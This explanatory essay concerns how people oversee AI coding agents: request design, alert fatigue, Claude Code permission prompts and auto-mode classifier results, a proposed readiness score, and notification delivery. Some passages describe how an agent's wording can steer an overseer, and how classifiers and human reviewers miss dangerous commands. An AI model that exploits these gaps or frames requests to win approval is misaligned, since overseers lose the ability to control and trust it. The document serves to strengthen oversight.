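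In other ways, the overseer has an easier job than the driver. A blocking request can often hold a deletion for hours, which gives the overseer time to think that a driver at 70 mph doesn't have. The overseer also usually answers one question and hands the work back, while the driver has to keep driving. An overseer who has doubts can ask the agent for more information.

Bad decisions are harder to detect in an office than on the road. A driver who steers badly drifts out of the lane within seconds, but nobody may notice that invoices are missing until the accountants look for them months later. Office overseers therefore get little feedback to learn from.

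The driving experiments may also give overly optimistic results. Most took place in simulators, and the sessions were usually too short for people to become bored or to trust the car too much. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, no research has tested takeovers by drivers absorbed in something as engaging as writing a complex paper or doing mathematics. Many overseers are doing that sort of work when an agent interrupts them.

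The general pattern carries over. A first response comes well before full understanding, people vary widely, and handovers go better when they are expected. The response time in the formula for the longest safe delay should therefore include a generous allowance for understanding the request. The five minutes assumed earlier may be far too little for a complicated request.

### Overseers called at night

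An overseer just woken by a phone call may also have sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. It usually lasts 15 to 30 minutes, though it can take hours to clear completely. It tends to be worse when people wake from deep sleep or are already short of sleep. It affects complex tasks more than simple ones, and accuracy more than speed.

*Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (Wertz, Ronda and colleagues, 2006) reports that a small group of people did worse on addition problems immediately after waking than later, after more than 24 hours without sleep. An engineer who is woken by a phone call and approves a command a minute later may therefore be using poor judgment, even if the response is quick.

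If an agent needs an answer within 15 minutes at 3 a.m., its overseer will probably be impaired the whole time. The best question is a simple one with a safe, reversible answer, such as whether to pause all work until morning. If the decision is complicated and can wait half an hour, the software should show the real deadline so that the overseer can wake up properly before deciding. A team with colleagues in another time zone can send the request to someone who is already awake.

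### Staying informed while the agent works

Overseers would have less to catch up on if they could follow the agent's work as it happened. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied this for waits of about 15 seconds to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily.

Ten of the 12 often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after catching it "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven looked at their phones or social media. People who turned away had to keep checking on the agent ("your vigilance is everywhere," said a participant in the later experiment), because it could finish, stall or need an answer at any moment.

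Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. It reads the agent's work and lists choices the agent made that the user never specified, along with ideas the user might want to explore. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but it can't change the agent's work. In the experiment, 16 people each used an agent for two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos, and the others built small web applications.

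| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| "I made more progress … while the agent is working" | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" | 4.5 | 5.0 |
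| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last five rows are median ratings on a seven-point scale. People felt more involved and less distracted. They also reported understanding the agent slightly better and noticing choices they had not asked for more often, but both increases could easily be due to chance, and 16 people may be too few to detect a modest improvement in either. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them used Sidecar to see what kind of game the agent was building and intervened before it had finished.

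The rating for mental demand doubled. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they also had to work out what Sidecar's suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. Suggestions about work too far ahead were the most tiring. The sessions lasted about an hour, so some of the effort may have come from learning a new tool, and some of the enthusiasm from its novelty.

Sidecar gives people a reason to stay at the screen, which makes sense for a 75-second wait. During an hour-long task, staying would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Sidecar can't help a developer who is in a meeting. Pu and colleagues also tried to have a language model predict how long each wait would be, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to use. An overseer who leaves will therefore often come back knowing very little, so the request has to include the information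 they lack.

### What a good request contains

A request should let someone who has forgotten about the task make a sound decision. For most requests, that takes six pieces of information:

- **The decision needed.** A question that the person can answer, placed first because a phone may show only the opening line.
- **The deadline.** A clock time, with the reason for it, so that the person can judge whether to answer now.
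- **The exact action.** The command, purchase or message itself, what it will affect, and whether anyone can undo it.
- **What the agent has tried.** This includes what it checked and what it could not check, which saves the person from suggesting things that have already failed.
- **The options.** At least one alternative to approval, with the main cost of each.
- **What happens without an answer.** The fallback, meaning what the system will do by a rule set in advance if nobody replies in time.

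Hospitals have tested a similar idea for shift changes, when a doctor has to make decisions about patients whom someone else has been treating and missing information can harm those patients. I-PASS, a method for these handovers, has five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, plans for what might go wrong, and a summary in the receiving doctor's own words.

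*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied the program's introduction at nine hospitals, covering 10,740 patient admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Doctors passed on better information without lengthening the spoken handovers, which took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program.

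The study compared each hospital before and after the programme, so other changes may have contributed. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in patients' health a less likely explanation. The programme also included training and feedback, so the results don't show how much the five-part structure achieved by itself.

SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a format nurses often use when phoning a doctor, is closer to an agent's request. Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, reviewed 11 studies and found significant improvements in eight of 26 patient outcomes. They judged the evidence moderate, and stronger for phone calls than for other uses. These results support giving the receiver a fixed set of facts in a fixed order, though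 the numbers are unlikely to be the same for software agents.

Here is a poor request from the agent in the earlier example, whose database server is running out of disk space:

> I found an unused table that's taking up space. OK to clean it up so I can finish the optimisation?

"Clean it up" hides a permanent deletion, and "unused" is a guess. The developer can't tell which database the agent means or how long the decision can wait. A better version would look like this:

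> I need a decision by 3.20 pm on whether to permanently delete last year's invoices from the live customer database. The command is `DROP TABLE invoices_old`, which would remove 4.1 million rows, and I found no backup. The disk will be full at about 3.30 pm, and customers will then be unable to pay. I have already deleted temporary files, which freed 2 GB and gained 20 minutes. The application's code does not use this table, but I could not check whether the finance team does. The options are (A) delete the table, which frees 12 GB, enough for about two hours; (B) pause the import of marketing data that is filling the disk, which will make tomorrow's sales report late; or (C) have someone with access to billing add disk space for $30 a month. If nobody answers by 3.20 pm, I will pause the import and keep the table.

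The longer message takes perhaps 40 seconds to read, but it gives the developer what they need to avoid a serious mistake. It also shows that the deletion would gain only two hours, which makes it a poor choice even if nobody needs the invoices. Writing out the options sometimes makes the question unnecessary. If the user has already said that late reports don't matter, for example, the agent can pause the import and send an ordinary notification.

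### When the wording steers the decision

The agent chooses which facts to include and how to describe them, so it can influence the overseer's decision without stating anything false. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked doctors and others to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among the doctors, 84 per cent chose surgery when the figures were given as the chance of surviving, but only 50 per cent did when the same figures were given as the chance of dying. An overseer could similarly give different answers about the same command depending on whether the agent wrote "frees 12 GB" or "destroys 4.1 million invoice records".

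The agent can mislead its overseer without intending to. If it has wrongly concluded that the table is unused, its summary will probably repeat the error with confidence, and an overseer who reads only the summary can't catch it. Claude Code's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the classifier for a related reason, but a person who has been away will almost always need some explanation.

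Leaving out recommendations altogether would also have a drawback. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which takeover requests that recommended a steering direction made drivers faster and safer and reduced their mental workload. In another experiment they cite, more assertive requests made drivers respond faster but didn't otherwise affect their performance. An agent can reasonably recommend an option if it gives its reasons, but it should use urgent wording only when there is a real deadline.

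One proposed remedy is to show the raw action beside the summary. The software around the agent, not the agent, would copy in the exact command, the name of the database and the number of rows affected. The developer could then see `DROP TABLE` next to "clean up" and notice the mismatch. Sidecar does part of this by letting users open a card about one of the agent's decisions and see the code or other evidence behind it. Pu and colleagues didn't test whether that evidence protects people from a misleading summary.

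The remedy also depends on the reader. A designer in the Sidecar study saw real gaps in her application's algorithm but considered them irrelevant, because she had deliberately left such details to the agent. She would have preferred to know where the agent got the spacing and the font. Someone like her couldn't use a raw database command to check the summary, so the software would need to describe the command's effect in plain language or send the request to a person who can read the command.

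Even an expert can learn little from a command such as `python cleanup.py`, which runs a script without showing its contents. The software could display the script, but a long one takes time to read. A dry run, which works out what a command would do without doing it, is often a better check. Its output, such as "deletes 1 table, 4.1 million rows, no backup found", comes from the database rather than from the agent's description. For an irreversible action, the software could also borrow the last step of I-PASS and have the overseer type the table's name before the deletion runs. This makes it harder to approve the deletion without noticing which table will be deleted, though it doesn't prove that the overseer understands the consequences.

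## Why people stop responding to frequent requests

A developer who has to type a table's name before each deletion will probably read the first few requests closely. By the fiftieth, typing the name may take no more thought than clicking "approve". This decline in attention is called alert fatigue, and it has at least three causes. People habituate to a signal they have seen many times, they learn to distrust a signal that is usually wrong, and they run short of time or concentration when too many requests come at once. The right remedy depends on the cause. Redesigning a familiar request might make people notice it again, but it won't restore the trust of an overseer who has learned that the requests are nearly always pointless.

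### Habituation to a familiar warning

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it begins almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings inside an fMRI scanner, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

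In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people once a day for five days while an eye tracker counted the points where their gaze rested. The average fell from 9.1 points per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

People can look at a warning less and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students had to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging the student's credit card. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 per cent of the forbidden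 apps at the start and only 55 per cent by the end, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day.

The permissions differed from app to app, and only the design stayed the same. A coding agent's permission prompts have the same problem, because they look identical whether the command lists files or deletes them.

Some of the decline may have had other causes. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they could learn that the warnings didn't matter, and students who rejected an app had to find another before they could finish the day's task. But a second group of students faced the same conditions with warnings whose appearance kept changing, and they still rejected 76 per cent of the forbidden apps at the end. The 21-point difference between the groups is good evidence that habituation caused part of the decline.

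### Distrust after false alarms

People also adjust their responses to how often a signal is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The others tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

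Probability matching, which here means responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. A person who responds to a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and misses a quarter of the real emergencies.

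Making an alarm seem more important may not make people much more likely to respond. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that tested 138 students, found that the alarm's importance and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

People ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people and alarms that were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When people could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most people ignored many of them. When they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even though checking took time away from another task. This benefit remained when checking took more work, but adding another task at the same time affected how people responded.

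### Why most alerts are false when danger is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, the rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports for auto mode in one test. Suppose it also flags 2 per cent of safe actions, which is an invented figure. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier flags 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is therefore 89 out of 2,087, or about 4 per cent.

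In general,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier flags, and $f$ is the share of safe actions that it flags by mistake.

| Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 2% | 4.3% |
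| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 2% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 2% | 0.4% |

Catching every dangerous action would hardly change the PPV. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4 per cent, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode in a separate test, would raise the PPV to 18 per cent. The last row shows that if agents become ten times safer and the classifier stays the same, each alert is about a tenth as likely to be correct.

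Alerts with a low PPV can still be worth examining. With the earlier figures of a $5,000 loss and an overseer who prevents 60 per cent of such losses, examining an alert that has a 4.3 per cent chance of being real is worth about $128. If examining an alert costs $15, the overseer should examine every one. But an overseer who matches probabilities, which is a natural reaction to false alarms, would examine only about one alert in 23, and so only about four of the 89 real ones. This estimate extrapolates beyond the evidence, since Bliss and colleagues tested no alarms that were true less than 25 per cent of the time.

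### Overload

A person can trust every request and still have too little time or attention to respond to them all. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for this problem in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, usually when they opened a patient's record, and the typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of them.

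Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept any given one, with a drop of about 30 per cent for each extra reminder. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 40 per cent of them, and the 30 per cent drop applies to each one added:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
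| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

In this example, a fourth reminder reduces the total number that the clinician accepts. The 40 per cent figure is invented, but at three reminders per visit, close to the real median of 3.2, it gives roughly the observed acceptance rate. The calculation also assumes that extra reminders cause the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. The analysis adjusted for only some of these differences.

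About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of these repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference, so being busy in general doesn't seem to explain the pattern. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. This may be because of differences between their patients.

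Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders. Responses to only one, for flu vaccinations, peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders is a small sample and clinicians who already saw thousands of reminders a year may have found a new one familiar from the first day. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

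A useful request can feel like a burden if it comes at the wrong time. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. Some felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. An overseer who says an agent's requests are no trouble may therefore have stopped reading them.

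### Alarms in hospitals and industrial plants

Monitoring software in intensive care units can produce too many alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

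Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89 per cent were false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97 per cent of those for one kind of slow rhythm.

A true alarm may not require action. After excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Including false alarms, staff would have heard nearly 300 of these alarms for each one that required treatment. Similarly, when an agent correctly reports a risk its overseer has already accepted, the overseer learns that these messages can wait.

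A few badly adjusted alarms can account for much of the noise. One patient produced 45 per cent of the alarms that the nurses checked, because the heartbeat signal was weak in most of the monitor's sensor readings. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, and a persistent irregular rhythm set off a separate alarm. That patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit and silencing the alarm for the known irregular rhythm would have prevented most of them.

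Drew and colleagues counted alarms and didn't measure how staff responded, but they describe a death at another hospital in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Newer devices have not solved the problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. In some hospitals, staff deliberately turned the alarms off.

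Refineries, power stations and chemical plants have guidelines on how many alarms one control-room operator should receive. The best known are EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that run industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Both treat a long-run average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes, and classes more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. It also reserves the word "alarm" for something that requires a response, so a message that only informs the operator should not be an alarm.

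By these standards, a single bed in the San Francisco hospital produced slightly too many alarms, and a nurse looking after two beds would have heard about one every four minutes, which is above the maximum rate. A coding agent that asks permission for one command a minute makes requests at five times the maximum rate. The limits don't apply directly to coding agents, since a control-room alarm may take several minutes to investigate and a permission prompt may take a few seconds. But if checking a command properly also takes minutes, an overseer who gets one request a minute can't check them all.

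### Permission prompts in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's article from August 2026, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

Many users also arrange to receive fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Like the hospital staff who switched off their alarms, these users can't respond to an important request if they have turned off the prompt for it.

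A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent. People reject plans more often, which may mean they review plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A safe plan may still not be what they wanted, and it is easy to change before work starts. To find out whether people notice danger, researchers need to include dangerous requests among those they review.

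Anthropic did this through a research company that recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

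| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had served as a second check, able to stop commands that the classifier missed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate how many commands both would miss.

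Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

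Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought habits from other software, or they may not have recognised the danger. They also had little to lose, since they were paid to test a product on code that nobody needs. An engineer working on a company's live database has much more reason to read a command. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often overseers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

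Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4 per cent. The use of real projects addresses one objection to the tester study, but users had chosen their own mode, and people may approve actions by hand because their work is risky, as Kunsman does at Gusto. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data.

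Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants customers to use auto mode, so an independent replication would be valuable. In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to approve actions every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison points out that auto mode let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access also means fewer decisions need a person, because an agent that can't reach the production database never has to ask about deleting from it.

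### Reducing alert fatigue

The most direct remedy is to send fewer requests, starting with those that need no decision. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant warnings about drug interactions. Pharmacists still overrode 86 per cent of the remaining warnings, down from 93 per cent before the change. This modest improvement suggests that removing obviously irrelevant warnings isn't always enough.

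Repeated requests are also worth cutting. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder about a patient, they dismissed later repeats 88 per cent of the time, and for drug alerts they did so 99.9 per cent of the time. If a developer has already refused to let an agent delete a table and the agent asks again an hour later, the developer will probably refuse again and find the next request easier to ignore. The software should record the refusal and ask again only if something relevant has changed, such as the discovery of a backup.

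Grouping requests reduces the number of interruptions but not the number of decisions. The New York clinicians usually saw their reminders together when they opened a patient's record, and were less likely to accept each one when there were more. A single "approve all" button for ten actions could be worse than ten separate prompts if nine of the actions are harmless and the tenth deletes the invoices. Grouping suits related, low-risk questions, such as the choice of colours and fonts for a page, but destructive actions should have their own prompts.

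A tiered system signals urgent requests loudly and routine ones quietly. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. But tiers work only if each alarm is in the right one. The San Francisco hospital's monitors had four levels, from a silent message to continuous beeping. The manufacturer's default for one abnormal rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps. That rhythm produced 4,361 alarms in a month, about 95 per cent of them false.

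*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, reports that three methods have worked in studies at single sites: sorting alerts into tiers, requiring a reason before someone can override a serious alert, and using software that learns which alerts a prescriber ignores and stops showing them. The third method looks risky for AI agents, because an overseer who is too tired to read requests will approve them all, and the software could then classify them all as unnecessary.

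The remedy for habituation with the best experimental support is changing how warnings look. Vance and colleagues used 16 designs, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days. Each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 2.7 per cent with a fixed design and 1.2 per cent with changing designs. Changing the design slowed the decline but did not stop it. An agent could vary the colour or border of its requests while keeping the facts in the same order, so that the overseer still knows where to find the deadline.

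Breaks may help too. The odds that a student rejected a forbidden app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, though the statistical evidence was borderline. In the laboratory, eye-tracking data suggested that overnight recovery shrank as the week went on. These breaks all lasted most of a day or longer, so the results don't show whether half an hour would be enough.

None of these changes would restore trust in requests that are usually wrong. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest letting the overseer quickly check whether a request is another false alarm, for example by comparing it with the output of a dry run.

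### Scoring an overseer's readiness

Software could also try to detect fatigue and stop accepting approvals until the person has rested. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes this in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the organisation that develops internet standards. The proposal is untested. Before accepting an approval, the software would calculate a Human Readiness Score between 0 and 1 from five measures of the person's behaviour:

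| Measure | Weight | Scores 1 when | Scores 0 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | Decisions take as long as is usual for this person in this session | Decisions take less than three seconds |
| Variety | 0.20 | Decisions vary | The last ten are identical |
| Written reasons | 0.20 | The person gives a reason every time the software recommends it | The person never does |
| Time | 0.20 | The session is in the first quarter of its maximum length | The session has passed its maximum length |
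| Signs of emotion | 0.15 | There are none | Response times are erratic, written reasons sound negative and the person reports being upset |

The score is the weighted average. The software would block the person's approvals if the score fell below 0.40 and the person showed at least one other sign of fatigue, such as three approvals in a row that each took less than ten seconds. The block would normally last 30 minutes. The person would get a message explaining it, but would never see the score.

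In one of Sato's examples, an agent that buys supplies for a company sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver spends less than three seconds on each, down from 45. Suppose the maximum session is eight hours, the last ten decisions were all plain approvals, and the approver has given no written reasons and shown no emotion. Speed, variety and written reasons each score 0, while time and emotion each score 1. The total is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the software blocks further approvals.

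The approver could avoid the block without becoming more attentive. If the software recommends a reason for every decision, typing "fine" on a quarter of them would raise the total to 0.40, which is not below the threshold.

The score would also miss people who never paid attention. Someone who approves every request after four seconds, from the start of the session, gets full marks for speed because that is their normal pace. Even with zero for variety and written reasons, their total in the first two hours is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. If other people behave like Anthropic's testers, this is a serious gap, because most of the testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session.

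Careful reviewers could lose points for correct decisions. If 97 per cent of requests deserve approval and each is independent of the others, a perfect reviewer has a 74 per cent chance of approving any ten in a row, and doing so would reduce their variety score to 0. If this reviewer is also at the end of a long day, has written no reasons and takes 27 seconds per decision instead of the usual 30, their overall score is about 0.37. The lack of written reasons counts as the further sign of fatigue, so the software blocks someone who is still reading every request.

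Researchers could test the score by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study, and checking whether people with low scores miss more of them. The planted requests would also measure attention directly, which might make the score unnecessary. But they would have to be rare, because each one is a false alarm and takes time from real requests.

The block can also prevent an urgent approval. If the database server's disk will be full in 30 minutes, a 30-minute block stops the overseer from approving anything before then. The overseer could still refuse a request during the block, but the software would need to ask someone else for approval.

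## Getting the request onto a channel the person is using

A rested, careful overseer can still miss a request that goes to the wrong device. In the earlier example, the coding agent could reach the developer only through a terminal window two floors above the meeting. If the team now connects the agent to the developer's phone, each request has to get through the agent's software, a delivery service run by Apple or Google, and the phone's settings before the developer can see it.

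### From sent to acknowledged

Software can check the early stages of this journey much more easily than the later ones:

| Stage | What has happened | What the software can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The delivery service has accepted the request | The service's reply |
| Delivered | The request has reached the phone | Sometimes, from the service's reports |
| Displayed | The phone has shown a banner or lit up | Sometimes, if the app on the phone reports it |
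| Seen | The person has looked at it | Only indirectly, for example from the person opening the app |
| Acknowledged | The person has deliberately replied | The reply itself |

Apple Push Notification service (APNs) carries notifications to iPhones and returns the code 200, meaning success, when it accepts one. In *Push notifications not received despite HTTP 200 from APNs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that some users received nothing even though APNs had returned 200. An Apple engineer replies that the users may have scheduled a Focus, a mode that silences all but selected apps. The phone then adds the notification to its list without waking the screen or showing a banner. In another thread, *Difference between Push delivery metrics in APNs console vs. 410 code*, a developer found that APNs returned far fewer "no longer registered" errors than Apple's console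 later counted, which suggests that APNs sometimes accepts notifications for apps that are no longer on the phone.

Google's equivalent is Firebase Cloud Messaging. Firebase's *Understanding FCM Message Delivery on Android* (2024) warns developers not to assume that a "delivered" message was displayed, because the app still has to show it. A banner can also be on the screen while the agent's software has no record of it. Google's software sometimes displays a notification on an app's behalf, and the app reports it only when it next starts, which may never happen.

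Both companies give developers statistics on delivery. Apple's console, for example, has an "aggregated view of delivery statuses" (9to5Mac, 2023). An agent can learn from such figures that a channel is unreliable, but not whether the developer has received the request about the invoices table.

### Why only the person can confirm receipt

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) examines a similar problem in computer networks, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check that every piece of the file arrives intact, but the receiving computer might still crash or write the file to its disk incorrectly. To make sure the copy is correct, the program has to read it back from the disk and compare it with the original. Once the program does that, even a perfect network only reduces how often it has to try again.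 The end-to-end argument is that some functions can work completely only with the help of the applications at the two ends.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trusted a network that checked data on every hop between computers. One of those computers had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data internally. No check covered that copying, so every hop passed its check while the fault gradually corrupted an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

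Saltzer and colleagues apply the argument to receipts as well. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but applications found this of little use. They needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the application at the far end could report that. In an escalation, the far end is a person, so the agent's software needs a reply from the developer. A report from APNs or the phone can't confirm that the developer has seen the request.

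Delivery reports are still useful. If APNs returns an error, the software can try another channel within seconds instead of waiting ten minutes for a reply that will never come. An intermediary can also take over responsibility for the message. Saltzer and colleagues note that a receiving computer could guarantee that its application will act, which removes the need for a final acknowledgement in some cases. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors treats trust as an important criterion for deciding when to hand over responsibility. Unlike a chat server, a human assistant who promises to find the developer may deserve that trust.

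The reply also has to come from the right person. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) tells of an alert reaching a team's Slack channel at 2.14 a.m. Nineteen seconds later, an AI helper posts a summary ending with "Acknowledged." The person in charge reads this on a phone in bed and goes back to sleep, believing an engineer has taken on the problem. The article names no company, so the story is best read as an illustration. A button that works only with the overseer's own login would avoid the confusion, because software could not trigger it by posting in a chat.

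A reply such as "seen, will decide by 3.15" acknowledges the request without answering it, so the software stops trying other channels but keeps the deletion on hold.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the request or the reply may have been lost. The software then has to send the request again, and the person may answer twice. Saltzer and colleagues point out that the network can't recognise this kind of duplicate, because the second request looks like a new message. Giving both copies the same request number solves the problem. Without it, a user who approves a dinner delivery by phone and again by email might get two dinners.

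### What Apple and Google promise

Neither company guarantees delivery. Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs* calls APNs a "best-effort service" that may reorder, delay or fail to deliver notifications. If a phone is offline, APNs may store a notification for up to 30 days, but the same document says it stores only one per app, usually the latest. Apple's *User Notifications updates* describes a queue, added in June 2024, that can hold several per app. Because the two documents conflict, an agent's designer should assume that only one is stored. If the developer's phone is off during a flight and the agent sends an urgent question followed by "all tests passed", the developer may receive only the second message after landing.

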